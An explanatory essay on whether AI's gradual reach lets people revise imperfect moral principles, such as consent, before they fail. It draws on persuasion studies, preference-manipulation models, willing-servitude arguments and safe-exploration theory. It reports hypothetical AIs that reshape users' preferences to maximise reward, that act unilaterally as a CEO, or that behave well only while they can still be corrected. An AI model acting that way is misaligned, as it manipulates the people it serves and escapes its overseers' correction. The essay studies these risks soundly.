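# Gradual exposure to new situations as a reason to trust imperfect moral principles in AI

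## Why moral principles fail in unfamiliar situations

A moral principle is a general rule for deciding what to do, such as "keep your promises" or "choose whatever produces the most happiness". People mostly learn such rules from parents and examples, and a few people, such as philosophers and legislators, write them down. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) write principles into a system's instructions and also train the system on examples of good and bad conduct, from which it learns further principles that nobody has put into words. Both kinds of principle come from familiar cases. Philosophers have long known that a principle that works well in familiar cases can give appalling answers in strange ones, and AI may make some of those strange cases real. A hopeful reply is that AI will reach new situations in small steps (gradual exposure), so that people can notice when a principle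 begins to fail and correct it.

A counterexample to a principle is a case in which following the principle gives an answer that is clearly wrong on reflection. Reflection matters because many correct answers feel wrong at first. The tested region of a principle is the range of situations in which people have applied it and checked its answers. The reach of AI is the range of situations and options that AI systems can bring about or act in at a given time. It grows as the systems improve and as people give them more work. Once this reach extends past a principle's tested region, the principle's good record is no longer a good guide to whether its answers will be right. The principle may still work in some situations beyond the tested region, but nobody can tell from the record alone how far.

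### Why moral theories agree in ordinary life

Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, illustrates the problem with the word "happiness". When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries rank highest. Latin American countries lead when the question is about positive emotion, and African countries lead when it is about how meaningful life is. Yet hardly anyone doubts that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander argues that a child learns the word from cases like these, in which good feeling and satisfaction with life go together, so the child can't tell from them which one the word refers to. Two people can therefore learn different concepts, agree on 99.9% of questions, and discover the difference only when asked to compare Finland with Costa Rica.

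Alexander thinks morality works the same way, and compares it to the rail map of the San Francisco Bay Area. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it makes no difference which one a passenger takes. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories agree on familiar cases because people fitted them all to the same everyday judgements, such as that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of happiness, and a religious moralist would each have rejected a theory that failed on those judgements. Their agreement in ordinary life is therefore no evidence that they will agree in unfamiliar situations. In Alexander's deliberately silly examples, utilitarianism eventually leads to a universe tiled with rats on heroin,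 and the religious theory leads to everyone singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Alexander is more troubled that one person usually follows both principles at once, and so finds the extreme conclusion of either one repugnant. He writes that utilitarianism works fine as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it becomes easy, utilitarians' values stay the same, but they now have new options and must choose between a version that favours making ever more people and a version that favours making none, both of which seem awful.

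Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through familiar situations and split in unfamiliar ones. The comparison slightly understates everyday disagreement, since people already argue bitterly about abortion and eating meat. Alexander also limits his worry to people who, like him, think morality depends on human conceptions of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of human opinion can answer that one theory is correct. But they still have to find out which one, and the everyday cases that would serve as evidence fit every theory.

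The economist Tyler Cowen has a more exact argument that moral theories run into trouble at the extremes, which *The train to crazy town*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, explains without the mathematics. Suppose option A is far better than option B in every respect except, possibly, total welfare, and B then gains welfare a little at a time while everything else stays fixed. Either B eventually overtakes A, however dreadful B is otherwise, or the value of each added unit shrinks towards zero, so that B never catches up. Any theory that ranks every pair of options and gives any weight to welfare has to accept one of these results. If B overtakes A, then enough barely pleasant lives can outweigh any quantity of torture. If B never does, the scale of a benefit stops mattering beyond some point. Everyday choices involve too little welfare for either result to show. Cowen concludes that utilitarian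 reasoning is "only a mid-scale theory", good for judging rent control and tariffs and bad for judging the whole of nature.

One way out of Cowen's dilemma, which the essay's author leans towards, is to deny that every pair of options can be ranked. But the theory then gives no guidance in some cases.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act on human intentions and values), calls situations of this kind "morally underdefined". His favourite example is the American secession crisis of 1860. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but it was unclear whether the president could stop a state from seceding, because the question had never come up. President James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not prevent it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers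 and prevented it. Both could find some support in precedent, and studying it further would not have shown which of them was extending it correctly.

A principle can be wrong in a situation, giving a definite answer that people reject after thinking it over. It can also give no answer, because several incompatible choices fit it equally well, and people then have to settle a question they have never settled before.

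Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* applies the problem to an AI. A company trains an AI chief executive to maximize its stock value. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public is repulsed, the government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such teddies, which bring them great prestige and run their social media accounts very well, as the AI had planned. Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly good nor clearly disastrous, and he says he would need to know more to judge it, especially whether the teddies can suffer.

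Armstrong thinks human values are under-defined in such cases but not undefined, since people reach judgements that are seldom stupid. Much may depend, though, on which analogy occurs to them first. The stakes can also be higher than in the teddies example. He imagines computer copies of human brains that abolish death but subtly change the personality of everyone copied. Going ahead and finding the decisive objection only afterwards would be a catastrophe, and existing moral practice does not settle how much change is too much.

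### What AI adds

Moral principles had this problem before computers, but philosophers could treat extreme situations as thought experiments because nobody could reach them. AI weakens that protection, partly by creating new options. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, point out that human moral intuition and moral theory developed in a world without AI, and warn that both might break down when faced with the strange minds that AI designers could produce.

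Scale is another reason, because an AI model applies its principles in all its conversations at once, whereas a human adviser with a bad rule harms a few dozen clients. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. If each of them consulted it once a week, a principle that failed one time in ten thousand would fail 80,000 times a week.

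Principles can also fail because they are applied too literally. A clerk who sees that a rule is about to produce an absurd result will often stop and call someone, whereas a machine may carry on. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, acknowledges that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can do harm when followed rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. The danger is greatest with an optimizer, a system that searches its options for the one that scores highest on some measure, because such a search tends to end at extreme options.

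Anthropic's remedy is to rely more on cultivated judgement, which can adapt to new cases. That probably helps with absurdities like the clerk's. But a system also learns its judgement from examples, and Alexander's child, who learned "happiness" from a millionaire and a prisoner, was using judgement too. Learned principles, like written ones, have been tested only in some situations, and it is harder to tell which ones.

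### An example: consent

"Do to people only what they consent to" is one of the best moral principles people have. It explains why theft and surgery on the unwilling are wrong, and it leaves everyone room to live as they choose. But people have tested it almost entirely in dealings between humans, where the person asking for consent has only modest power over what the other person wants. As AI's reach grows, it can remove that limit in four stages: giving advice, persuading better than any human, altering what people want, and creating minds built to consent.

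The consent principle works for advice. When someone asks an AI system about a rash or a lease, they are free to ignore the answer. Consent permits the conversation but rules out, for example, secretly passing it on to the landlord, which is what most people would want on reflection. Even here, though, the principle has weak spots. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might come away with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. Severe signs of distorted belief, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers measured the potential for harm and mostly did not know what happened afterwards, so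 the finding is only a warning. Still, approval in the moment is similar to consent, and users gave it slightly more often when there were signs of potential harm.

Persuasion puts more strain on the principle, and AI is already some way into this stage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted them by 12.9. In a further experiment, participants each had a £1 bonus and could give some of it to charity. Professional canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised them by about 21 pence. The AI's advantage vanished when the researchers held it to human typing speed and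 message length, and its effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months. The participants were also paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and most persuasion happens in other settings.

Nobody forced the donors, so the donations are acceptable under the principle. But consent matters partly because it is good evidence of what a person wants, and that evidence weakens as whoever is asking becomes more skilled. Participants were also very poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate statements in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied. Requiring informed consent is a sound fix, but applying it now takes more than asking people whether they feel informed.

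The principle can give conflicting answers once AI can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man named Bob and an AI that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, even in a future where he has come to believe them. If he did become a believer, he would want to see them, even in a future where he had stopped believing. Each exposure is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, so the first scores −100 and each later one scores +100. If the AI maximizes the total over three or more steps, its best policy is always to convert Bob. He would refuse this if asked beforehand but be grateful for it afterwards.

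Counting only the earlier answer would have the AI feed Bob conspiracy theories indefinitely if he started out as a believer. It would also condemn much that people approve of. Kanwal and Tran (2026) observe in *Constructive Alignment* that moral education and public health campaigns against smoking deliberately try to change what people want, and that the institutions involved see this as part of their job. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and every one either allowed influence that seems objectionable or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many settings. Consent is morally underdefined here in Armstrong's sense.

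Bob is invented, but a study found a mild version of his case. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk every weekday for four weeks with versions of one AI model that the researchers had adjusted to be more or less eager for a relationship. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the aloof ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, they grew sadder about ending the conversations and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. The effects were modest, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Even so, people came to want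 more AI companionship while enjoying the conversations less, and on any day they could have truthfully said they were there by choice.

Minds built to consent are still hypothetical. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) supposes that some future AI systems matter morally for their own sake, and that people design them to want only to serve. The servants are joyful and free to leave, and no one overwrote any earlier desires to make them this way. They gladly consent when asked. If "people" includes such beings, as it seems it should if they matter in the way people do, the principle permits whatever their makers ask of them.

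Bales admits there is a case for this arrangement, since both the servants and their owners are happy. He argues against it by analogy with a wife who buys only the clothes her husband prefers and invites only the guests he wants. Her willingness does not reassure anyone, and the AI servant is even more servile, because the wife presumably keeps some desires of her own. His argument assumes that a being's autonomy depends on its relations to others and on where its desires came from, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. Schwitzgebel and Garza give a harsher case that depends less on them. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, they worry about human-grade AI created with a desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators' benefit. If consent is all that matters, someone who wants to do a terrible thing to a person need only create a person who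 will agree to it. The consent principle, which exists to limit what the powerful may do to others, then limits nothing, and I think most people would count that as a counterexample.

The principle is worded the same way at every stage, from the lease to the cheerful sacrifice. People who trust gradual exposure expect that problems with persuasion and altered wants would lead someone to revise the principle before anyone built a mind that would make that sacrifice.

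## The argument that gradual exposure makes failure manageable

The hope that people will revise the consent principle in time combines several claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true. In order, they are:

1. AI's reach grows in small steps.
2. When AI's reach goes a small step beyond a principle's tested region, the principle's answers there are only slightly wrong.
3. People notice the error before AI takes the next few steps.
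4. People can undo the harm that has happened by then, or can bear it.
5. People then revise the principle correctly, and the revision takes effect before the error grows much worse.

If all five hold, a principle can be safe enough to use now even though it gives terrible answers in remote situations.

Once people have revised the principle and checked its answers in the new situations, those situations become part of the tested region, and the process repeats from there. Instead of a principle that works everywhere, people only need one at each step that works slightly beyond the situations already tested.

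Suppose a charity starts using an AI canvasser that persuades better than any human, and a month later many donors regret what they gave. The charity refunds them, and a regulator decides that consent to a donation counts only if the donor still agrees after a week without contact with the canvasser. The revised principle handles persuasion fairly well but fails for minds built to consent, which would still agree a week later. But people will have the chance to revise it again before anyone can build such minds, so the regulator doesn't have to anticipate every case now.

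Some donors were still worse off for a month. "Safe enough" means the harm along the way is small enough to accept, and people may reasonably disagree about how much that is.

### What happens without each premise

Suppose AI's reach jumps from persuading donors straight to building minds. The first failure anyone sees may then be the mind that cheerfully sacrifices itself, and nothing people learned from the donor cases will have prepared them for it. They could still recover if they noticed the failure at once and the harm was bearable, but the main reason to expect either was that failures would start small. Even continuous growth can be too fast for people to learn from, as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, have objected.

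Gradual exposure doesn't help much if a small change in the situation can cause a large error. For example, a principle might allow the owner of a program to delete it. If a modest technical improvement gave a program experiences of its own, the same principle would permit something close to killing, and people would not have seen any slightly wrong deletions first that could have alerted them to the problem.

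If people don't notice errors, they will count each new situation as tested when the principle has in fact failed there. Their confidence will grow without justification as AI enters more situations. They won't repair the harm or revise the principle, because they won't see any need to.

If the harm is permanent and too great to bear, noticing it within an hour and writing a perfect correction the next day would help only in later cases, and there may not be any. In Armstrong's example of the brain copies, the people who would have to object are the ones whose personalities have changed.

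If revision fails, the original failure continues even though people understand it. They may be unable to agree on a new principle, or they may fix only the symptom, for instance by banning one canvassing script while the charity writes another.

So noticing, repair and revision keep the harm limited. Small steps and small errors matter because they make these three likely. Someone who gives up either small steps or small errors needs another reason to think that people will cope.

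### Learning ethics from experience

The general idea is much older than AI. The American philosopher William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address he gave at Yale and published in 1891, denied that anyone could make up an ethical philosophy in advance. He argued that nothing is good unless some being with feelings wants it, and that whatever anyone wants has some claim to satisfaction. But these wants can't all be satisfied at once, so every arrangement sacrifices some of them. The best arrangement satisfies as many as possible while frustrating the rest as little as possible, and nobody can deduce that arrangement from a principle. People have to try one and see how much outcry follows.

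James therefore compared ethics to physics, where conclusions must be open to revision "from day to day". He thought existing customs had already survived the largest experiment available, so in a conflict the presumption should favour them. This is close to trusting a principle in the situations where it has been tested. But he also thought every real dilemma is a new situation for which no earlier rule is quite adequate, so custom could never be the final authority.

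James was confident that people would notice mistakes. If a philosopher makes a bad one, he wrote, "the cries of the wounded will soon inform him of the fact." His own examples make "soon" hard to believe. He listed slavery and judicial torture among the practices that had slowly given way to complaints, and enslaved people had been complaining for thousands of years. James added that philosophers learn this way only so far as they are open to complaint, which is a demanding condition. Some mistakes may also draw no complaints, as with Bales's willing servants.

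A reader can accept James's method without accepting his theory of value. Someone who believes that moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants can treat new cases as evidence about those facts, much as a physicist treats new measurements.

The philosopher Karl Popper applied similar reasoning to politics. The rise of fascism and the Second World War prompted him to write *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and *The Poverty of Historicism*, which tried to explain the origins of totalitarianism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He contrasted the Utopian engineer, who draws up a blueprint of the ideal state and then rebuilds society to match it, with the piecemeal engineer, who makes small changes and learns from the mistakes. Popper's piecemeal engineer goes "step by step", compares the results he expected with the results he got, and avoids reforms so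 large that he could not tell which change caused which effect, according to a passage quoted in an essay on the economics website Econlib.

Popper advised reformers to take small steps, but the claim that AI's reach will grow in small steps is a forecast. A minister can delay the next reform until the results of the last one are known. No single person can delay AI development in that way, and a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at about the same time. Even if the new model is only slightly better than the old one, its effects on that many people may be impossible to disentangle, and Popper would then presumably have thought the step too large.

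The Econlib essay raises another doubt. Americans widely agree that their health care system has serious flaws, and it grew out of the kind of piecemeal reform that Popper recommended. Corrections that are each sensible when people make them can still add up to a bad system. If that happened to a moral principle, people would have responded to every failure they noticed and still ended up with a principle nobody would have chosen.

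An anonymous reader of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* made a similar argument in reply to Alexander, using his rail map. In the reader's account, the shared stretch of track is the established world, and people have been carefully exploring just beyond it, adding to their moral code and reworking the old parts to fit. The reader declines to choose in a thought experiment where both options are repugnant. The reader argues that a morality works only in certain worlds, so anyone who proposes one should describe those worlds and say how people can make sure of staying in them.

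This reader wants people to widen the range of familiar situations and keep the world within it, so they have to make change gradual themselves. The pace would be very slow, with whole lifetimes spent on small additions. Another reader doubted that such a pace was still possible, because each new technology raises questions that the old rules never addressed. The rules of a sixteenth-century Scottish barony, for example, are no guide to factory farming, and keeping moral ideas in agreement is probably getting harder every decade.

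### The argument applied to AI

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument about AI in August 2019. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed that there was about a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. He called the number extremely rough. His main reason for optimism was that AI would develop gradually, so people could correct systems as they went along. He also thought AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone.

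Shah's example was fairness. Researchers noticed that AI systems treated some people unfairly, which led to a great deal of research on the problem. Developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. This is decent evidence that people notice such failures and can bear them for a while. It is weaker evidence that people can correct them, since even a lot of research on a problem may not solve it.

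Shah knew that others expected developers to patch the visible fault, redeploy the system and hope for the best. He had more faith in AI researchers than MIRI did, and said he wasn't sure why they differed. He also thought that nearly every route to extinction involved an AI deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI doing so earlier, when less was at stake.

Shah did allow for an exception, in which people could slowly hand power to AI systems that do things better than they can, without being deceived, until the systems run the whole economy and people have little say in it. This exception matters more for moral principles than for the kind of risk he was discussing, because every handover would be voluntary and so would satisfy the consent principle.

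Shah also suggested dividing the work over time. Researchers could aim to ensure the safety of AI systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as humans, and then ask those systems to help with whatever comes next. Safety would improve alongside capability, and people could leave the strangest problems to successors with better tools. One such problem is that AI might put people in situations where their own values stop giving sensible answers. This may be a poor problem to postpone, because it could damage the judgement people would need to solve it.

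In a later interview, Shah was less hopeful about institutions. Robert Wiblin reports that Shah expects governance to fall behind in an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement), while safety research largely keeps pace with capabilities. Researchers could therefore know how to correct a principle well before any government required it. Shah also said that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a lot from one version to the next, so developers should test for present-day harms before every launch. This is a reason not to assume that a small step always brings a small error.

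OpenAI has adopted this reasoning as policy. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, to arrive in a single moment. On that view, people could only practise for that moment and treat current systems with more caution than their power seemed to call for, which is why OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In this "continuous world", the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so releasing systems in stages helps safety.

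OpenAI qualifies this view, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also wants to act before risks fully materialize and says it may keep some models in controlled settings or offer them only to trusted users, so its policy relies partly on foresight. Because OpenAI makes money by releasing models, it has a reason to find the view that gradual exposure makes failure manageable attractive, whether or not it is true.

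Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also predicts that there will be no distinct "AGI moment", but it follows that there will be no clear interval between the arrival of AI that can do expert research on its own and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. Anyone who plans to have such AI solve the safety problems first, as Shah partly did, can't assume that there will be time. The post recommends many overlapping safeguards, before and after deployment, since no single insight will be enough.

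The economics blogger Nicholas Decker uses the argument against pausing AI. He was responding to *AI 2040*, a proposal to stop development at a high level of capability, use the AI to research alignment, and only then resume development. Decker doubts that a pause would lead to any deep discoveries, because researchers learn by working with actual systems. He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. After metal fatigue brings down a plane, regulators require inspections that catch it. Engineers also test for problems in advance and build in redundancy, so they don't need a crash to address every problem.

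Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and after some months he does neither. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, all stronger than they are, and they aren't worried because beatings have corrected every problem so far. But Decker has behaved well only because he is weak, so his record is poor evidence of what a million strong copies would do. An AI's behaviour, unlike metal fatigue in an aircraft, might also depend on whether its inspectors have power over it.

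Alexander's objection is about an AI that only appears to accept its principles, whereas the five premises are about an AI that sincerely follows a principle that turns out to be bad. But the objection does show that the argument also depends on the AI continuing to apply its principle once people can no longer correct it. Otherwise, people who watch the AI apply the principle are testing one that it will later abandon.

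### The alternative of settling morality now

A defender of gradual exposure can admit all these weaknesses and still argue that the alternative is worse. If people chose a final morality today and built it into AI systems, they could easily choose wrongly, because many theories fit the familiar cases. New cases would then reveal the mistake, but no one could correct it. James scorned this option, asking his audience to imagine Calvin, Kant or Schopenhauer deciding what everyone must think. He said that even the best people are blind to many goods, and he preferred permanent chaos to any single philosopher's rule.

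Let *p* be the chance that today's best principle would eventually lead to disaster. If people make it permanent, they face a risk of *p*. If they keep it open to revision, there is a chance *q* that they fail to correct a bad principle in time, and a chance *r* that they revise a good one into a bad one. The total risk is then *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With invented values of 50% for *p*, 40% for *q* and 10% for *r*, making the principle permanent carries a 50% risk of disaster and keeping it open to revision carries 25%. The lesser harms that occur along the way would have to add up to a great deal to outweigh that difference.

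If *p* is only 10%, however, the risk is 10% with a fixed principle and 13% with revision. People who are nearly sure of their principle have reason to fear that later generations, or persuasive AI systems, will talk everyone out of it. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure today. But the calculation shows that being open to revision carries its own risk, which depends on how well people revise.

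The comparison also leaves out a third option, to keep revising but let AI's reach grow more slowly. More time to notice and correct failures would probably lower *q*. Decker's objection to a pause has less force here, because people would still be using real systems and learning from them. So the case against a final morality does not support expanding AI's reach as fast as possible.

### Why remote counterexamples still matter

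Strange thought experiments still matter to defenders of gradual exposure. They think the cheerful sacrifice might happen, and they rely on people revising the consent principle before it does. The principle is wrong as a general rule, in the way that a bridge that holds cars may be unable to hold a train. People can sensibly use it for years, but they need to know if cases like the cheerful sacrifice are likely to arise.

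Remote counterexamples also make revision easier. If people know that a mind built to consent would defeat the consent principle, they know roughly where to expect trouble, and they can start to worry when AI begins changing what people want. They can test proposed corrections against the same case. A little thought shows that the regulator's one-week rule fails for minds built to consent, so nobody needs to build such a mind to find out that the rule will need replacing.

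Although James insisted on experience, he also reasoned from an imagined case. He described a world in which millions live in permanent happiness on the condition that one lost soul, far away, leads a life of lonely torture. He thought people would see at once, without having to try it, that accepting this bargain would be hideous, even as they felt the impulse to take it.

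## Conditions under which learning step by step is safe

Computer scientists study a mathematical version of this problem. A machine that learns by trial and error tries many actions and keeps the ones that work, which is a poor method if one of those actions would destroy it. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the Berkeley researcher Plaut describes the worst case, which he calls "Heaven or Hell". A machine must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no way to tell which is which, so it can only guess, and it can't undo its choice.

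Any proof that a machine can learn safely therefore needs assumptions that rule this case out. These assumptions are similar enough to the five premises to be useful, but the proofs treat the distance between two situations as a number, and nobody knows how to measure the distance between two moral situations.

### Safe exploration

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, looked for the best setting of a system without trying any that fall below a safety threshold. One of their tests involved therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord, where doctors must keep the patient comfortable while they look for the most helpful setting. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to a robot that might move somewhere it can't leave.

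Their guarantee has four main requirements. The explorer must start somewhere safe and must know a number L, the most that safety can change over one unit of distance. It must be able to measure safety at the points it visits, though the measurements can be noisy. And it may only go to places from which a safe route leads back. If a place meets the last requirement, the explorer may visit it when

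known safety − L × distance ≥ threshold,

where the distance runs from a point whose safety the explorer already knows. When measurements are noisy, "known safety" means the lowest value they leave plausible.

Suppose an explorer stands at point 0 on a line, where safety is 3. The threshold is 0 and L is 1, so safety falls by at most 1 per unit. The rule permits a move as far as point 3, since 3 − 1 × 3 = 0. There the explorer measures 1.5 instead of the worst case of 0, so the rule permits another 1.5 units. At point 4.5 the measurement is 0.5, so the next limit is point 5. The measurement at point 0 could not guarantee that point 5 was safe, but the explorer gets there without taking a risk by measuring along the way. The moves become shorter as safety falls, and the explorer would have to stop at point 5 if safety there measured 0.

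The safe start corresponds to a principle's tested region, and L to the claim that a small step beyond it makes the principle's answers only slightly wrong. Measuring corresponds to people noticing errors, and having a way back corresponds to their being able to undo harm. But the explorer has two advantages over people who rely on gradual exposure. The rule sets the length of each step, so the explorer doesn't depend on steps happening to be small. Revision also takes no time, because the explorer works out the new limit while standing still.

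Now suppose that safety falls from 3 at the start to 2.5 at point 2, and then by 4 for each further unit. The explorer still believes that L is 1, so the rule permits point 3 as the first move. Safety there is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. The starting measurement and the arithmetic were right, but the explorer had the wrong L and no earlier measurement to correct it.

An explorer who assumed that L was 4 would have gone to 0.75, then to about 1.45 and 2.11, and finally to 2.625, where safety is exactly 0. On the gentler ground, assuming 4 would have wasted many moves. People who don't know how abruptly a principle can fail have to risk either going too far or wasting moves. A less wasteful precaution is to take shorter steps than the rule permits. Someone who believed that L was 1 but moved half a unit at a time would have measured a safety of 2.5 at point 2 and 0.5 at point 2.5, and could have worked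 out from the drop that L was at least 4. This doesn't always work. If safety had fallen by 10 per unit after point 2, the same half step would have brought it down to −2.5.

The original algorithm needs L in advance, but some popular versions leave it out when calculating which points are safe, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Turchetta and colleagues also left it out of that calculation when they tested their method on maps of Mars. Their simulated rover had to explore an area of 120 by 70 metres that contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that it could enter but not leave. The method explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe move. A version that enforced the slope limit without checking that the rover could return soon left it stuck. Shah's exception, in which people gradually hand over power by choice, could go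 wrong in the same way if every step is acceptable but people cannot take the power back.

The rover test also used a weaker safety standard. The proof limits the chance of any unsafe move over the whole journey, which makes a rover very cautious, so the researchers aimed for safety at each step instead. The difference is large on a long journey, because if each step has an independent 1% chance of disaster, a hundred steps have a 63% chance of at least one.

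Noise in the measurements is tolerable because it is as likely to make them too low as too high. Measurements that are always too high are much worse. Suppose safety at point 3 is 0.5 but the explorer measures 1.5. The explorer will go on to point 4.5, where safety could be as low as −1. People's judgements of AI may be biased in this way, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study rated potentially harmful conversations slightly higher.

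*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that Sui and colleagues' reachable area grows by adding every point that must be safe given the points already in it, until no more qualify. Even a perfect explorer will therefore never find a better point that lies beyond a dangerous strip. A defender of gradual exposure can accept this limitation, but it matters if the best moral principles are hard to reach from the present ones by small, harmless revisions.

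### Asking for help

Nobody could give a value of L for the consent principle. The method in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) doesn't require one, because the machine has a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor.

To explain why a mentor is needed, Plaut gives the example of a robot that has learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase in the way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, and more thought about the training won't settle the matter, so it has to ask someone.

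In the mathematical model, the machine makes a long series of decisions, and at each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm, and the machine never observes that chance. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole series is the product of these chances. The goal is for the machine to end up almost as safe as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of its decisions.

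They assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with a loss of safety of at most L times the distance between the two situations. This is again the claim that small steps bring small errors, but here the machine doesn't need to know L.

This assumption alone does not make learning safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a machine that asks its mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with two possible actions, only one of which is right. Knowing the right action in one section does not help the machine choose in the others.

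Suppose a machine faces a million situations spread evenly along a line of length 1, which is divided into 10,000 sections, with L = 1. If it asks for help 500 times, it learns the right action in at most 500 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly about 475,000 times. Each wrong action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, but the chance that none of them does is less than 1 in 100,000.

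The premise that a principle's answers will be only "slightly wrong" can mean that they cause mild harm, which people can notice and repair, or that they carry a tiny chance of terrible harm, which looks like no harm until it happens. Gradual exposure helps much less in the second case, and these tiny chances add up quickly at the scale at which AI is used.

A machine can learn safely if the mentor's decisions follow a rule from a family simple enough for a machine to learn in settings where no mistake is catastrophic. The machine mostly follows the rules that have matched the mentor best so far. It asks for help occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too different from every case in which it saw the mentor choose the action it is about to take. As the number of decisions grows, the machine's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions that need help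 both shrink to zero.

That share can shrink extremely slowly. The proven upper limit on the number of requests grows roughly as *N* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *N* is the number of decisions and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million decisions is about 100,000 requests if *n* is one and about 720,000 if *n* is ten. With ten, the limit doesn't fall to one request in ten until the machine has made 10⁴² decisions. A real system might do far better than this worst-case limit, though Plaut says the related algorithm in his later work isn't meant for practical use. But describing a moral situation probably takes many more than ten numbers, so the proof gives little reason to expect that AI could soon manage without supervision.

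*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to machines that never get a fresh start and whose actions permanently change the situations they face later. These conditions are closer to those AI faces in the world, but the guarantee still requires a mentor and a reliable way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar.

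Plaut's account of experiments with the video game CoinRun suggests that recognizing unfamiliar situations may be the harder part. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI player learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the player ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand wall. They then gave it several ways of deciding when to hand over to an expert. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods was to hand over when the player's confidence in its next move was low. The other was to hand over with a fixed probability at every moment, so that long, unsuccessful attempts usually ended in a handover to the expert. Plaut points out that this worked only because running to the wall was harmless.

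Moving the coin barely changed the picture, but it changed which action was right. Similarly, a program that has just begun to have experiences might look much like its predecessor, and an AI following a rule that permits deleting the program might see no reason to ask first.

When the AI asks its mentor for help, it needs a good answer. Plaut and colleagues compare the AI's performance only with its mentor's, and suggest that if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for some use of AI, it may be better to avoid that use. In new moral situations the mentors would be people, who may disagree or have no settled view, as Americans had none on secession in 1860. The mathematics also assumes that the mentor's way of deciding never changes, but an AI that can change what people want could change its mentor's answers.

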